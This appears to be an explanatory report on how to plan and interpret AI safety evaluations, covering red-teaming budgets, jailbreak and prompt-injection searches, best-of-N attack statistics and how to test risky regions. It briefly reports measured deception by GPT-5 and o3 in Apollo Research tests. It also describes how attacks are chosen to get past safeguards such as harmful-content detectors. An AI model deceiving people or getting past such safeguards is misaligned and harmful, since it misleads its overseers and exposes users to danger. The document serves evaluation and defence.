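OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on red-teaming. They prioritized violent attacks, biological weapons, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The table lists some of this work.

| Danger | Who searched | Effort | Result |
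|---|---|---|---|
| Planning violent attacks | 25 people with defence, intelligence or security backgrounds | Side-by-side comparison with an older model, o3 | Testers judged GPT-5 the safer model 65% of the time |
| Biological weapons | 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 of them practically useful |
| Biological weapons | Testers on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes, of 6 kinds |
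| Prompt injections | Two outside groups | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| 18 kinds of harm | More than 70 Microsoft experts, with automated tools | Several weeks and almost a million conversations | As safe as o3 or safer in most areas |

The biologists' 380 hours were less than 8% of the total. They took about eight hours per report, but 127 hours per report that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. (OpenAI says its monitoring system would have blocked all three.)

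OpenAI used its biological results to judge chemical dangers too. This requires fewer tests but could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) names biology as the area of highest concern and says the company did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, citing the strong international controls on such weapons. Those controls are a reason to expect less harm, but they are not evidence of what the model can do.

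More recent releases have used much more automated search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one A100 chip running for 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests. Four private red-teaming organisations also searched for more than a month, concentrating on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts one part of the automated search at 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its search methods have become more efficient, so the lower number doesn't show that the company searched less thoroughly.

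By comparison, human experts sometimes get as little as 10 hours to explore a whole area of misuse, according to Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming*. Faculty sells automated red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in making this point.

### How an adaptive search concentrates

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system in which one language model writes tests for another and a third grades the results. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 categories of failure, so categories with more failures tend to get more tests.

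In one run of 99 tests on a chat model, the first 12 tests scanned the categories and found no failures. The 13th found the first failure, in a category where the model accepts an earlier falsehood and builds on it. Of the remaining 87 tests, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories, compared with about 15 under an even division. The highest risk score, which combines severity with factors such as reproducibility, rose from 0 to 4.37 out of 5.

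A few early results can cause this concentration. Suppose one category has had one failure in two tests and the other 11 have each had one test with no failure. Thompson sampling picks the failing category next about 19% of the time, compared with 8% if it chose evenly. If the category's next four tests all produce failures, the share rises to about 53%.

The extra tests show whether a weakness persists in different settings and how severe its consequences can be. But the other ten categories shared only 29 tests after the scan, or about four each counting the scan itself. If a category passed all four, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 53%, even for tests written in the same way. A category where 10% of tests fail has a 90% chance of passing its one initial test, so the search can easily start with a lesser weakness.

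Zhang and colleagues also require each new test to differ from earlier ones, for example in subject, language or format. The model that writes the tests receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five highest-scoring ones, and records what it has changed. The rule makes it harder for the search to collect 58 versions of the same failure. An old idea can still return once it drops off the list, and the paper does not measure the rule's effect separately.

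The diversity rule also doesn't send more tests to the neglected categories, because it varies tests only within the category the system has chosen. A minimum number of tests for each category would help, but a minimum of five for each of the 12 categories would use 60 of the 99 tests and leave 39 for following leads.

### Using the finds without reading them as rates

Worst-first search makes the most sense when the developer would delay a release over a single reproducible failure. Suppose region C's failure rate is 0.01%. An evaluator sampling ordinary requests would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A red-teamer whose attempts are 100 times as likely to succeed would need about 300. Attackers will also search for failures after release, so a persistent red-teamer's attempts may resemble real attacks more than a sample of ordinary messages does.

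Red-teaming also gives the developer specific vulnerabilities to fix. The best universal jailbreak from the automated search on GPT-5.6 initially succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on none. That result covers only one jailbreak, and other testers later found more.

The number of failures found can be a misleading measure of risk because it also depends on which model writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, using every pairing of seven test writers and seven graders, all of them models. The share of tests it failed ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. When the graders instead scored its answers to a fixed set of prompts, the range was 0% to 5.5%. On average, it failed 58% of the tests written by GPT-5.5 and 13% of those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

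Differences in grading probably explain only a small part of this. When six other models re-graded 282 tests from one run, they agreed with the original pass or fail verdict 98.9% of the time. The choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation between combinations, and the choice of grader for 6%. Each combination had only one run, so chance also contributed to the variation.

Running more tests can make the measured failure rate stable, but the rate still depends on the search. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the average failure rate across the seven graders moved by only 0.1 percentage points between the 225th and 285th test. Zhang and colleagues say their results describe what the search finds, not how often failures occur in real use.

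A side-by-side comparison is more informative about which of two models is safer. In OpenAI's test on violent attacks, the red-teamers saw answers from GPT-5 and o3 together without knowing which was which, so the same people sent both models the same requests. The result still applies only to the requests those people chose to send.

Tests that provoke failures sometimes rank models in the same order as ordinary use does. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran tests designed to elicit deception and found it in about 4% of runs with GPT-5's reasoning model and 8% with o3. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of the GPT-5 model's responses as deceptive and 4.8% of o3's. The provoked rates were nearly twice as high, and the gap could be much larger in other cases.

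### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to measure the best performance someone could get from a model, not its typical performance. For GPT-5, OpenAI tried different prompts, extra software around the model and custom training, including a version trained to help without refusing. It still described the results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because more effort might reveal more.

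Part of the budget should therefore go towards making each attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts with a simple set-up and once in 50 with better tools and instructions. A budget that covers 1,000 simple attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Even if preparing the better set-up costs as much as 850 attempts, the remaining 150 give a 95% chance.

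Repeating the same task is less clearly worthwhile. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can do any of a set of dangerous tasks, and can't tell which are easiest, trying more tasks is usually better than repeating a few. Some tasks may be impossible for the model, and the evaluator learns nothing by repeating those. Repeats are useful when one task is dangerous enough by itself, or when an attacker could keep trying it.

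Thinking time is another form of effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score. If performance is still rising at the highest setting tested, the evaluator has little reason to think the model has reached its limit.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted prompt injections from outside material 99.79% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. If a few targets were easy and the rest nearly impossible, most attackers could still fail after 1,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore reports results for one set of jailbreak tests by number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it resists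 every attempt.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to forecast this growth. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $A_n$ be the share of requests that succeed at least once in $n$ attempts. For a larger number of attempts $N$,

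$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by $10^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values the researchers used in a simulation, one attempt succeeds on about 9% of requests. With 100 attempts each, 74% of requests succeed at least once, and with 1,000 attempts nearly 90% do.

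Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the result for 1,000, and report an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) The fitted numbers apply only to the requests, attack method, model and grader used in the fit, so a new set of requests needs a new fit.

Rankings based on a single attempt can also be wrong. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but was ahead by the 15th. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo et al., 2025) reports a similar reversal between two automated search rules on GPT-4o. With one attempt, the rule that explored more succeeded on 29.8% of instructions, compared with 36.6% for the other. With ten attempts, it succeeded on 93.3%, compared with 85.6%.

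The forecast doesn't help if every attempt fails, because the best fit then sets every request's chance of success to zero and predicts that no attempt would ever succeed.

### What a search that finds nothing supports

A null result is more informative when the search was more likely to find the failure. Let $d$ be the chance that the search would have found the failure if it existed. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that it exists by $1-d$. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can give real help with a weapon. A null result lowers this to 17% if $d$ is 80%, but only to 44% if $d$ is 20%.

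Evaluators usually don't know $d$, but they can estimate it roughly from past searches. The biologists who tested GPT-5 found one practically useful jailbreak per 127 hours. At that rate, a 10-hour search has about an 8% chance of finding one, and a null result would lower the evaluator's estimate from 50% to 48%. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only three finds.

The rule of three also applies to search time. If a team decides in advance to search for 100 hours and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finds is about one per 33 hours for testers with the same skills and methods. A team that stops after its first 100-hour gap between finds can't claim this bound, because a long enough search will have such a gap by chance.

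One search can miss a lot. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

Four private organisations found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which included leaving the model's abilities largely intact. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI's searchers had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and their jailbreaks may not have met the criteria set for the outside teams. If each of four teams had an independent 50% chance of finding an existing weakness, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But teams with similar tools and instructions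 are likely to miss the same things, so four null results are weaker evidence than that figure implies.

An evaluator can estimate $d$ more directly by giving the red team a model with a planted weakness, without telling them what it is. If the team finds it in two of ten trials, then finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that nothing is there. The planted weakness has to be about as hard to find as a real one, which is difficult to judge.

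Developers can also remain cautious after a null result. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It kept the previous model's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, the public version. Positive results can also be unclear. A version without safeguards scored within the danger range on a test of its ability to run manipulation campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated targets instead of people.

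### Detecting a danger threshold on a limited budget

The hardest tasks are often the most expensive, so an evaluator may drop them first. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how dropping them affects the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a danger threshold. A model crossed the threshold when it could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days.

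The simulation projected AI ability every three months from 2025 to 2030, using METR data in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months. The cost of running a task was proportional to its length, so a 12-day task cost about as much as 290 one-hour tasks. A full evaluation included tasks the model would complete between 10% and 90% of the time. With less money, the simulated evaluator dropped the hardest tasks first.

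Bova compared two ways of estimating capability. The first fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's success rate as tasks get harder, and uses the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time as the estimate. The second adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, weighting harder tasks more, to imitate the usual practice of tracking a benchmark score.

The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely to miss it for the whole period. This is expected because a model can't score points on hard tasks that the evaluator has dropped, whereas the fitted curve extends beyond the tasks that remain.

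The comparison favours the logistic method because the simulated models' success rates followed logistic curves of a fixed slope. Bova found that the slope varies considerably between real models. A real model might also do well on every step of a long task but be unable to combine the steps, or it might suddenly gain that ability. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore fit the curve, but also run a few of the hardest tasks to check it.

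## How wrong risk weights distort the conclusions

Evaluators use risk judgements to decide where to test, and they also use some of them to calculate an estimate from the results. A wrong guess about where to test mostly makes the estimate less precise, while a wrong number in the calculation shifts it. Most of the examples below start from the severity-weighted plan, which allocates 79, 312, 526 and 83 of the 1,000 tests to regions A, B, C and D respectively. The true prevalence is 0.279% and the true expected harm is 0.0459 per input.

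### Reading pooled results as a failure rate

On average, the severity-weighted plan produces about 20 failures: 6 in region B, 5 in C, 8 in D and almost none in A. Dividing 20 by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 2.0%, seven times the true prevalence. Averaging the severities in the same way gives an expected harm of 1.42 per input, 31 times the true figure.

A bigger budget makes the wrong figure look more certain without correcting it. The usual 95% confidence interval around 2.0% runs from 1.1% to 2.9% with 1,000 tests, and from 1.7% to 2.3% with 10,000.

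Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced this mistake with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated every answer from a language model. They drew samples in which answers that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then averaged the ratings as if the samples were random. The correlation between ratings and selection was only 0.029 when they sampled 5% of the answers, but the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time. Adding an automatic grader's predictions doesn't solve the problem, because the grader's errors in a skewed sample differ from its errors overall.

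This mistake makes the result depend on how the tests were allocated. The same system would have a pooled failure rate of 0.28% under proportional allocation and 3.3% under equal allocation. Any report that divides failures by tests without giving the exposures is therefore suspect. If the report lists results by region, anyone who knows the exposures can correct the figure.

Kawano and colleagues point out that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's interest, so their chances of selection are unknown. Attack success rates from red-teaming have a similar problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat such a rate as an estimate that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have and what conditions they work under.

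### An exposure that is out of date

Suppose long unattended tasks make up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary questions. The true expected harm is then 0.136 per input, but the evaluator still multiplies region D's failure rate by 0.1%, so the estimate stays near 0.046, about a third of the true value.

The 83 tests in region D measured its failure rate without bias. Running a hundred times as many tests in every region would cut the standard error from 0.011 to 0.0011, but the estimate would still be near 0.046.

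The prevalence estimate is less distorted. True prevalence is now 0.368%, so an estimate of 0.279% is about a quarter too low. Moving one input from region A to region D adds about 0.1 failures but 10 units of harm, so an exposure error matters most when it involves severe failures.

This error shows up in usage records after release, when a sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 100 long unattended tasks instead of the expected 10. The test results don't reveal it, but before release the evaluator can still recalculate the estimate with other plausible exposures to see how much it changes.

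### A failure rate guessed too low

Suppose the evaluator has the right exposures but guesses that region C fails 0.01% of the time, when the true rate is 1%. This could easily happen if experts underestimate what a new model knows, as many recent forecasters did. The severity-weighted rule then assigns 150, 591, 100 and 159 tests to the four regions, so C gets 100 instead of 526.

The estimate of expected harm is still right on average, because the evaluator uses the guess only to plan the tests. But the estimate's standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.020, which makes the 1,000 tests only as precise as about 330 well-allocated ones.

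There is also a 37% chance that all 100 tests in region C pass, even though C accounts for 41% of expected harm. When that happens, the estimate averages 0.027, and the usual formula gives a standard error of only about 0.005. A typical 95% interval would end below 0.04 and miss the true value of 0.0459. Importance sampling with a poor classifier produces the same combination of a low estimate and an interval that is too narrow.

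Replacing the observed zero for region C with the guessed failure rate raises the standard error only to about 0.006, because the guess was the original mistake.

The table shows what happens with other guesses for region C, assuming the evaluator guesses the other regions correctly.

| Guessed failure rate in C (true rate 1%) | Tests in C | Standard error of expected harm | Chance that C shows no failures |
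|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 770 | 0.013 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 526 | 0.011 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 260 | 0.013 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.020 | 37% |

Guessing a region's risk ten times too high reduces precision about as much as guessing it ten times too low. However, the low guess is far more likely to leave a dangerous region with no recorded failures, so an evaluator who is unsure should lean towards the higher guess.

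The usual confidence interval has zero width when nothing fails, and it is unreliable for small samples more generally. In simulations with 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over accuracies from 0% to 100%, and the intervals are much less reliable when failures are rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that for samples of 15 to 100 pass-or-fail results, common 95% intervals contained the true rate about 83% of the time overall and 17% in the worst case. The Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width even when nothing fails, contained it 95% of the time overall and 91% in the worst case.

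With 100 tests in region C and a true failure rate of 1%, the usual interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time.

An evaluator can spot this error by calculating how much harm a region could still contribute when its tests found no failures. A hundred tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on region C's failure rate, which corresponds to an expected harm of 0.056. That is twice the estimate for all regions combined, so the total depends heavily on a region that the evaluator has barely measured.

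### A region with no tests

An evaluator might skip region D because it accounts for only 0.1% of use. The data would then be consistent with any failure rate in D from 0% to 100%. At 100%, region D alone would contribute 0.1 to expected harm, more than twice the true total for all four regions.

Leaving region D out of the sum amounts to assuming that it contains no failures. The estimate then averages 0.036, which is 22% too low, and its standard error doesn't account for the missing region. The omission matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know prevalence, since D can add at most 0.1 percentage points.

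Readers of a report that lists the number of tests in each region can easily see when a region is missing, but they are less likely to notice when all of a region's tests cover one small part of it. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. But an evaluator could run 526 tests in region C with such prompts and still miss most of the ways ordinary users ask about dangerous science.

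### A severity that answers a different question

Suppose the developer's severities are those of the running example, but the evaluator scores region A as 1 and the other three regions as 5. The expected harm is then 0.010, and region B seems to cause 77% of it. Those figures are correct for the evaluator's scores, but they don't measure the expected harm under the developer's severities.

Wrong risk weights can reverse a decision. Suppose an update halves the failure rate for coding agents in region B but doubles the rate for long unattended tasks in region D. Expected harm rises by 0.002 with the developer's severities but falls by 0.0035 with the evaluator's, so the update looks like an improvement only with the evaluator's.

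Severity scores also affect how many tests each region gets. Under the evaluator's scores, the four regions get 298, 587, 99 and 16 tests. The developer can later apply the intended severities to each region's failure rate, and the new estimate will be right on average, but its standard error will be 0.021, nearly twice what a plan built for those severities would give.

Because no test result can show that a severity score is wrong, evaluators can look for conclusions that change when someone else's reasonable scores replace the original ones.

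Using the same scores to choose tests and to measure success can also hide errors in those scores. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, for example, judged their adaptive rule by the fixed scores it used to choose tests. If those scores rated a serious kind of failure as trivial, the rule would avoid testing for it, and its measured success would barely fall.

The definition of a failure can go wrong in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of counting an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". An evaluator could measure that rate precisely without learning anything about safety.

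### A strong prior inside the estimate

Evaluators sometimes include prior beliefs in the estimate itself, which can help when tests are few. Suppose the evaluator describes region C's failure rate with the distribution Beta$(1, 999)$. Its average is 0.1%, and it counts as much as 1,000 earlier tests with one failure. After $k$ failures in $n$ new tests, the estimate is

$$\frac{1+k}{1000+n}.$$

With one failure in 100 tests, which matches the true rate of 1%, the estimated rate is 2/1,100, or 0.18%. Under the updated distribution, the chance that the rate is 1% or higher is only about 1 in 5,000. Region C's apparent contribution to expected harm falls from 0.019 to about 0.0035.

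The estimate improves slowly with more tests. If 1% of the new tests fail, the estimate reaches 0.5% after 800 tests and 0.9% after 8,000.

To check for this problem, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with a weak prior. If the evaluator assumes beforehand that every failure rate is equally likely, the same results give an estimate of 2.0%, 11 times the original estimate. A difference that large means the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

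#### Borrowing from other regions

A prior can also enter through smoothing, in which a statistical model pulls the estimate for each thinly tested group towards the rate it expects for such groups. In the method that Kawano and colleagues use, the smoothed estimate is roughly

$$\gamma_i \hat p_i + (1-\gamma_i)m_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+d_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the group's own estimate, $d_i$ is that estimate's variance and $m_i$ is the rate the model expects. The number $\tau$ describes how far true rates typically lie from the model's expectations. A group with few tests has a large $d_i$, so its own results get little weight.

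Suppose region D has 8 failures in 83 tests, an observed rate of 9.6%. If the model is set up with an expected rate of 2% and a typical difference of one percentage point, the smoothed estimate is 2.7%. Smoothing then removes most of the evidence that region D is unusually dangerous.

Smoothing often works well when the groups are similar. In the two datasets that Kawano and colleagues studied, it gave more accurate estimates than using each group's results alone, and the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. The model has the most influence on small groups, so smoothing is poorly suited to a small region that differs greatly from the rest.

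#### Why a cautious prior may not be cautious

A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another, so choosing a pessimistic prior is not always safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) demonstrates this with self-driving cars that have driven many miles without a fatality. The prior that gives the highest expected fatality rate leads to too much confidence that the rate is below a given limit.

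The same thing can happen in region C. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and then 100 tests pass. The expected failure rate after the tests is highest, at about 0.14%, if the prior puts the remaining 10% of belief on a rate near 1.1%. But 100 passes are good evidence against a rate that high, so confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% rises to 96%. If the prior had put the 10% on a rate barely above 0.1%, the tests could hardly have distinguished that rate from 0.1%, and confidence would have stayed at about 90%.

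*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that whether a prior is conservative also depends on the results observed and the statistical model. An evaluator who calls a prior conservative should therefore say which claim it is conservative about. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that an assessment can be "dangerously optimistic" if its prior misrepresents the assessor's beliefs.

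### An old ranking and a new safeguard

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured what happens when red-teamers rely on outdated beliefs about which attacks work. The researchers ranked 30 known attacks by how often each had succeeded on an earlier set of 50 harmful requests. They then tried up to five attacks on each request in a new set, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the target, and repeated this with three different safeguards around the model.

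They compared the old ranking with three alternatives. The first used Thompson sampling to update the ranking after each request. The second asked a language model to adjust the old ranking to suit each request, and the third combined the two methods. The table shows the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within five attempts.

| Safeguard | Old ranking | With updating | With a language model's guidance | With both |
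|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Check of what the request is really after | 62% | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| Comparison of answers to altered copies of the request | 51% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Separate model that detects harmful content | 19% | 25% | 28% | 35% |

With the detector in place, attacks chosen using the old ranking succeeded on 19% of requests, compared with 35% when updating and guidance were used together. An evaluator using the old ranking would conclude that the detector had cut the success rate by three quarters, from 77% to 19%. With updating and guidance, the rate fell by 57%, from 80% to 35%. The old ranking therefore made the system look safer than it was. Even 35% may be too low, since each request was tested with only five of the 30 attacks.

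The detector changed which attacks worked best. The old ranking's top attack dropped out of the top ten, and its seventh-place attack became the most successful. The other two safeguards affected the comparison less, and with them the old ranking did almost as well as the alternatives.

The old ranking was very useful while conditions stayed the same. With no safeguard in place, trying the attacks in ranked order succeeded on 77% of requests, compared with 19% for random order. Discarding past results whenever something changes would therefore waste a lot of information.

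Updating alone recovered only part of the difference. With the detector, its results also varied by 7 percentage points depending on the order of the requests, compared with 1 point when updating was combined with guidance. Thompson sampling starts from the old ranking, so it wastes some attempts on attacks that no longer work before it shifts away from them.

### How a neglected region stays neglected

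Evaluators often use one evaluation's results to plan the next, which can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the evaluator starts with the severity-weighted plan and then divides each new budget in proportion to the failures found in each region last time. On average, region C falls from 526 tests to 265, then 52, then 6. By the fourth evaluation, region D gets about 965 of the 1,000 tests, although C still causes 41% of expected harm.

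The number of failures found in a region depends on both its failure rate and the number of tests run there. If tests are assigned by past failure counts, a region that got more tests last time will show more failures and so get more tests next time.

Researchers have studied this loop most closely in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple model with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, with a probability equal to that area's share of all incidents recorded so far, and can record crime only there.

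If both areas have the same crime rate, the records never become a reliable way to tell. The long-run share of patrols each area gets is random, and its distribution depends only on how many recorded incidents each area starts with. If each starts with one, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to the same area.

If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with 11%. The software ranks the areas correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

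Evidence from outside the feedback loop helps only partly. When Ensign and colleagues added crimes reported by residents, the split of patrols became less extreme but still did not match the crime rates. To correct this, they discarded records more often from areas that police patrolled more heavily, which serves the same purpose as an importance weight. In their simulations, the patrols then settled close to the correct split.

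The model is very simple, but simulations with real crime data also show the loop. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the commercial system PredPol to drug crime in Oakland, California. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the system would have led police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal.

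*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It compared PredPol with two versions of an older method that sends police to recent crime hot spots. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

Under PredPol, the distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight scenarios, compared with six under the hot-spot method based on one month of data and only three under the version based on a longer history. PredPol was still the most accurate of the three on average in seven scenarios, so good average accuracy doesn't rule out a growing bias.

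The loop varied in how steadily it grew and which areas it favoured. In some scenarios, a shift in reported crime drew patrols to new neighbourhoods and temporarily reduced the imbalance. When the simulation used all types of crime, PredPol's patrols tended to drift towards white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that seems to be evidence against this. It found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. But the trial did not examine how patrols became concentrated after long use of the algorithm, when the loop would matter.

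AI evaluators have an advantage over these systems because they know how many tests each region received. Dividing failures by tests removes the loop in the example above, as long as every region gets enough tests. If a region gets no tests, its risk weight will stay where the evaluator first set it.

A region with few tests can have nearly the same problem. If the evaluator guesses that region C fails 0.01% of the time, 100 tests without a failure will seem to confirm the guess, and the next plan will again give C about 100 tests. Even if C actually fails 1% of the time, there is a 13% chance that two such evaluations in a row find no failures.

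User reports after release can break the loop for some failures. People whose files a coding agent has deleted will probably complain. But somebody who gets real help with a weapon has no reason to report it, so a lack of complaints about region C would be only weak evidence that it is safe. Similarly, in a simulation of Bogotá by Semsar and colleagues, software that used victims' crime reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, whatever the true crime rate.

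### Why capability claims suffer differently

Pooling tests from dangerous regions makes the estimated failure rate too high, while underestimating exposure or using a strong optimistic prior makes it too low. A bad allocation by itself only makes the estimate less precise, and more tests can fix that.

Reweighting the results can't correct a mistaken claim that a system lacks a dangerous capability, because it can change how much a discovered failure counts but can't recover one that nobody found. If evaluators search in the wrong place because the risk weights were wrong, the usual result is false reassurance.

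Suppose a red team has 300 attempts and thinks one style of attack will expose a weakness, so it spends 270 attempts on that style and 30 on another. If only the second style can expose the weakness, and each attempt with it has a 1% chance of success, the team has a 26% chance of finding the weakness. It would have had a 95% chance if it had used the second style for all 300 attempts.

If the team finds nothing but assumes that its search had a 95% chance of finding the weakness if it existed, it will lower its estimate of the probability that the weakness exists from 50% to about 5%. With the true chance of 26%, the estimate should fall only to 43%. The wrong judgement both weakens the search and makes the team overrate what the search achieved.

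The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that red-teaming results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

A positive finding depends much less on the initial judgement, because a reproduced failure counts however poorly the team chose where to look. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 526 tests in region C have a 41% chance of producing at least one false failure. An expert can check a flagged answer fairly quickly, but the team has no equally quick way to check for a failure that the search missed.

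## Combining the methods and reporting the result

The methods can work together in one evaluation. In the running example, the evaluator might sample all four regions to estimate expected harm, and separately red-team region C to see whether the model can help with dangerous science at all. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the question, and which results would change the release decision.
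2. Fix the regions, with an exposure, a severity and a guessed failure rate for each.
3. Choose a method for each question, depending on how reliable the guesses seem.
4. Set aside part of the budget as a reserve that ignores the guessed failure rates.
5. Run the tests, and record each input's chance of selection.
6. Weight the results by exposure and severity, then repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions.
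7. Publish enough detail for readers to try assumptions of their own.

### From the question to the method

The question affects the test conditions as well as the choice of inputs. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at its lowest reasoning settings, because those cover the vast majority of use, and capability evaluations at maximum effort, to get an upper bound.

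The evaluator also has to decide which claims the results must support. Hait simulated a comparison of two systems over four regions, in which testing continued until the confidence interval showed which was better. When every region needed its own interval that stayed valid throughout testing, the median number of paired tests was between 4,520 and 5,280, depending on the allocation. With one interval for all use, the median was 965 when tests were distributed like real use and 765 with a better allocation. Dropping the separate claims therefore saved far more tests than improving the allocation. But separate intervals remain valid if somebody later changes the exposures.

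| Question | If the guesses seem reliable | If they seem doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail? | Neyman allocation, with importance weights inside regions | Proportional allocation |
| How much harm does it do? | Neyman allocation with severity | Exposure times severity, or a pilot and a second stage |
| Can it fail in this way at all? | Red-teaming in the highest-risk region | Some tests in every region, then red teams with different methods |
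| What should the developer fix first? | Most tests where severity times failure rate is highest | Thompson sampling, with a minimum for each region |
| How rare is a failure that ordinary tests would miss? | An altered model that fails in the same ways | Ordinary tests and an upper bound |

A guess is fairly reliable if it comes from recent tests of a similar model and the failure requires no new skill. In the running example, this is true of regions A and B but not C and D, so one evaluation may need both columns. Red-team attempts need their own budget and results table because nobody knows how likely each attempt was to be selected.

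### Holding back a reserve

Suppose the evaluator divides 800 of the 1,000 tests by the severity-weighted Neyman rule and spreads the other 200 equally, 50 to a region. Both parts are random samples of a size fixed in advance, so the evaluator can pool them within each region. The table shows the effect on the estimate of expected harm when the guessed failure rates are right, and when the evaluator guesses 0.01% for region C instead of 1%.

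| Plan for 1,000 tests | Standard error, guesses right | Standard error, C misjudged | Chance of no failures in C, if misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.0114 | 0.0197 | 37% |
| 200 spread equally | 0.0115 | 0.0176 | 27% |
| 400 spread equally | 0.0119 | 0.0161 | 20% |
| 200 spread by exposure | 0.0122 | 0.0215 | 43% |
| All 1,000 spread equally | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 8% |

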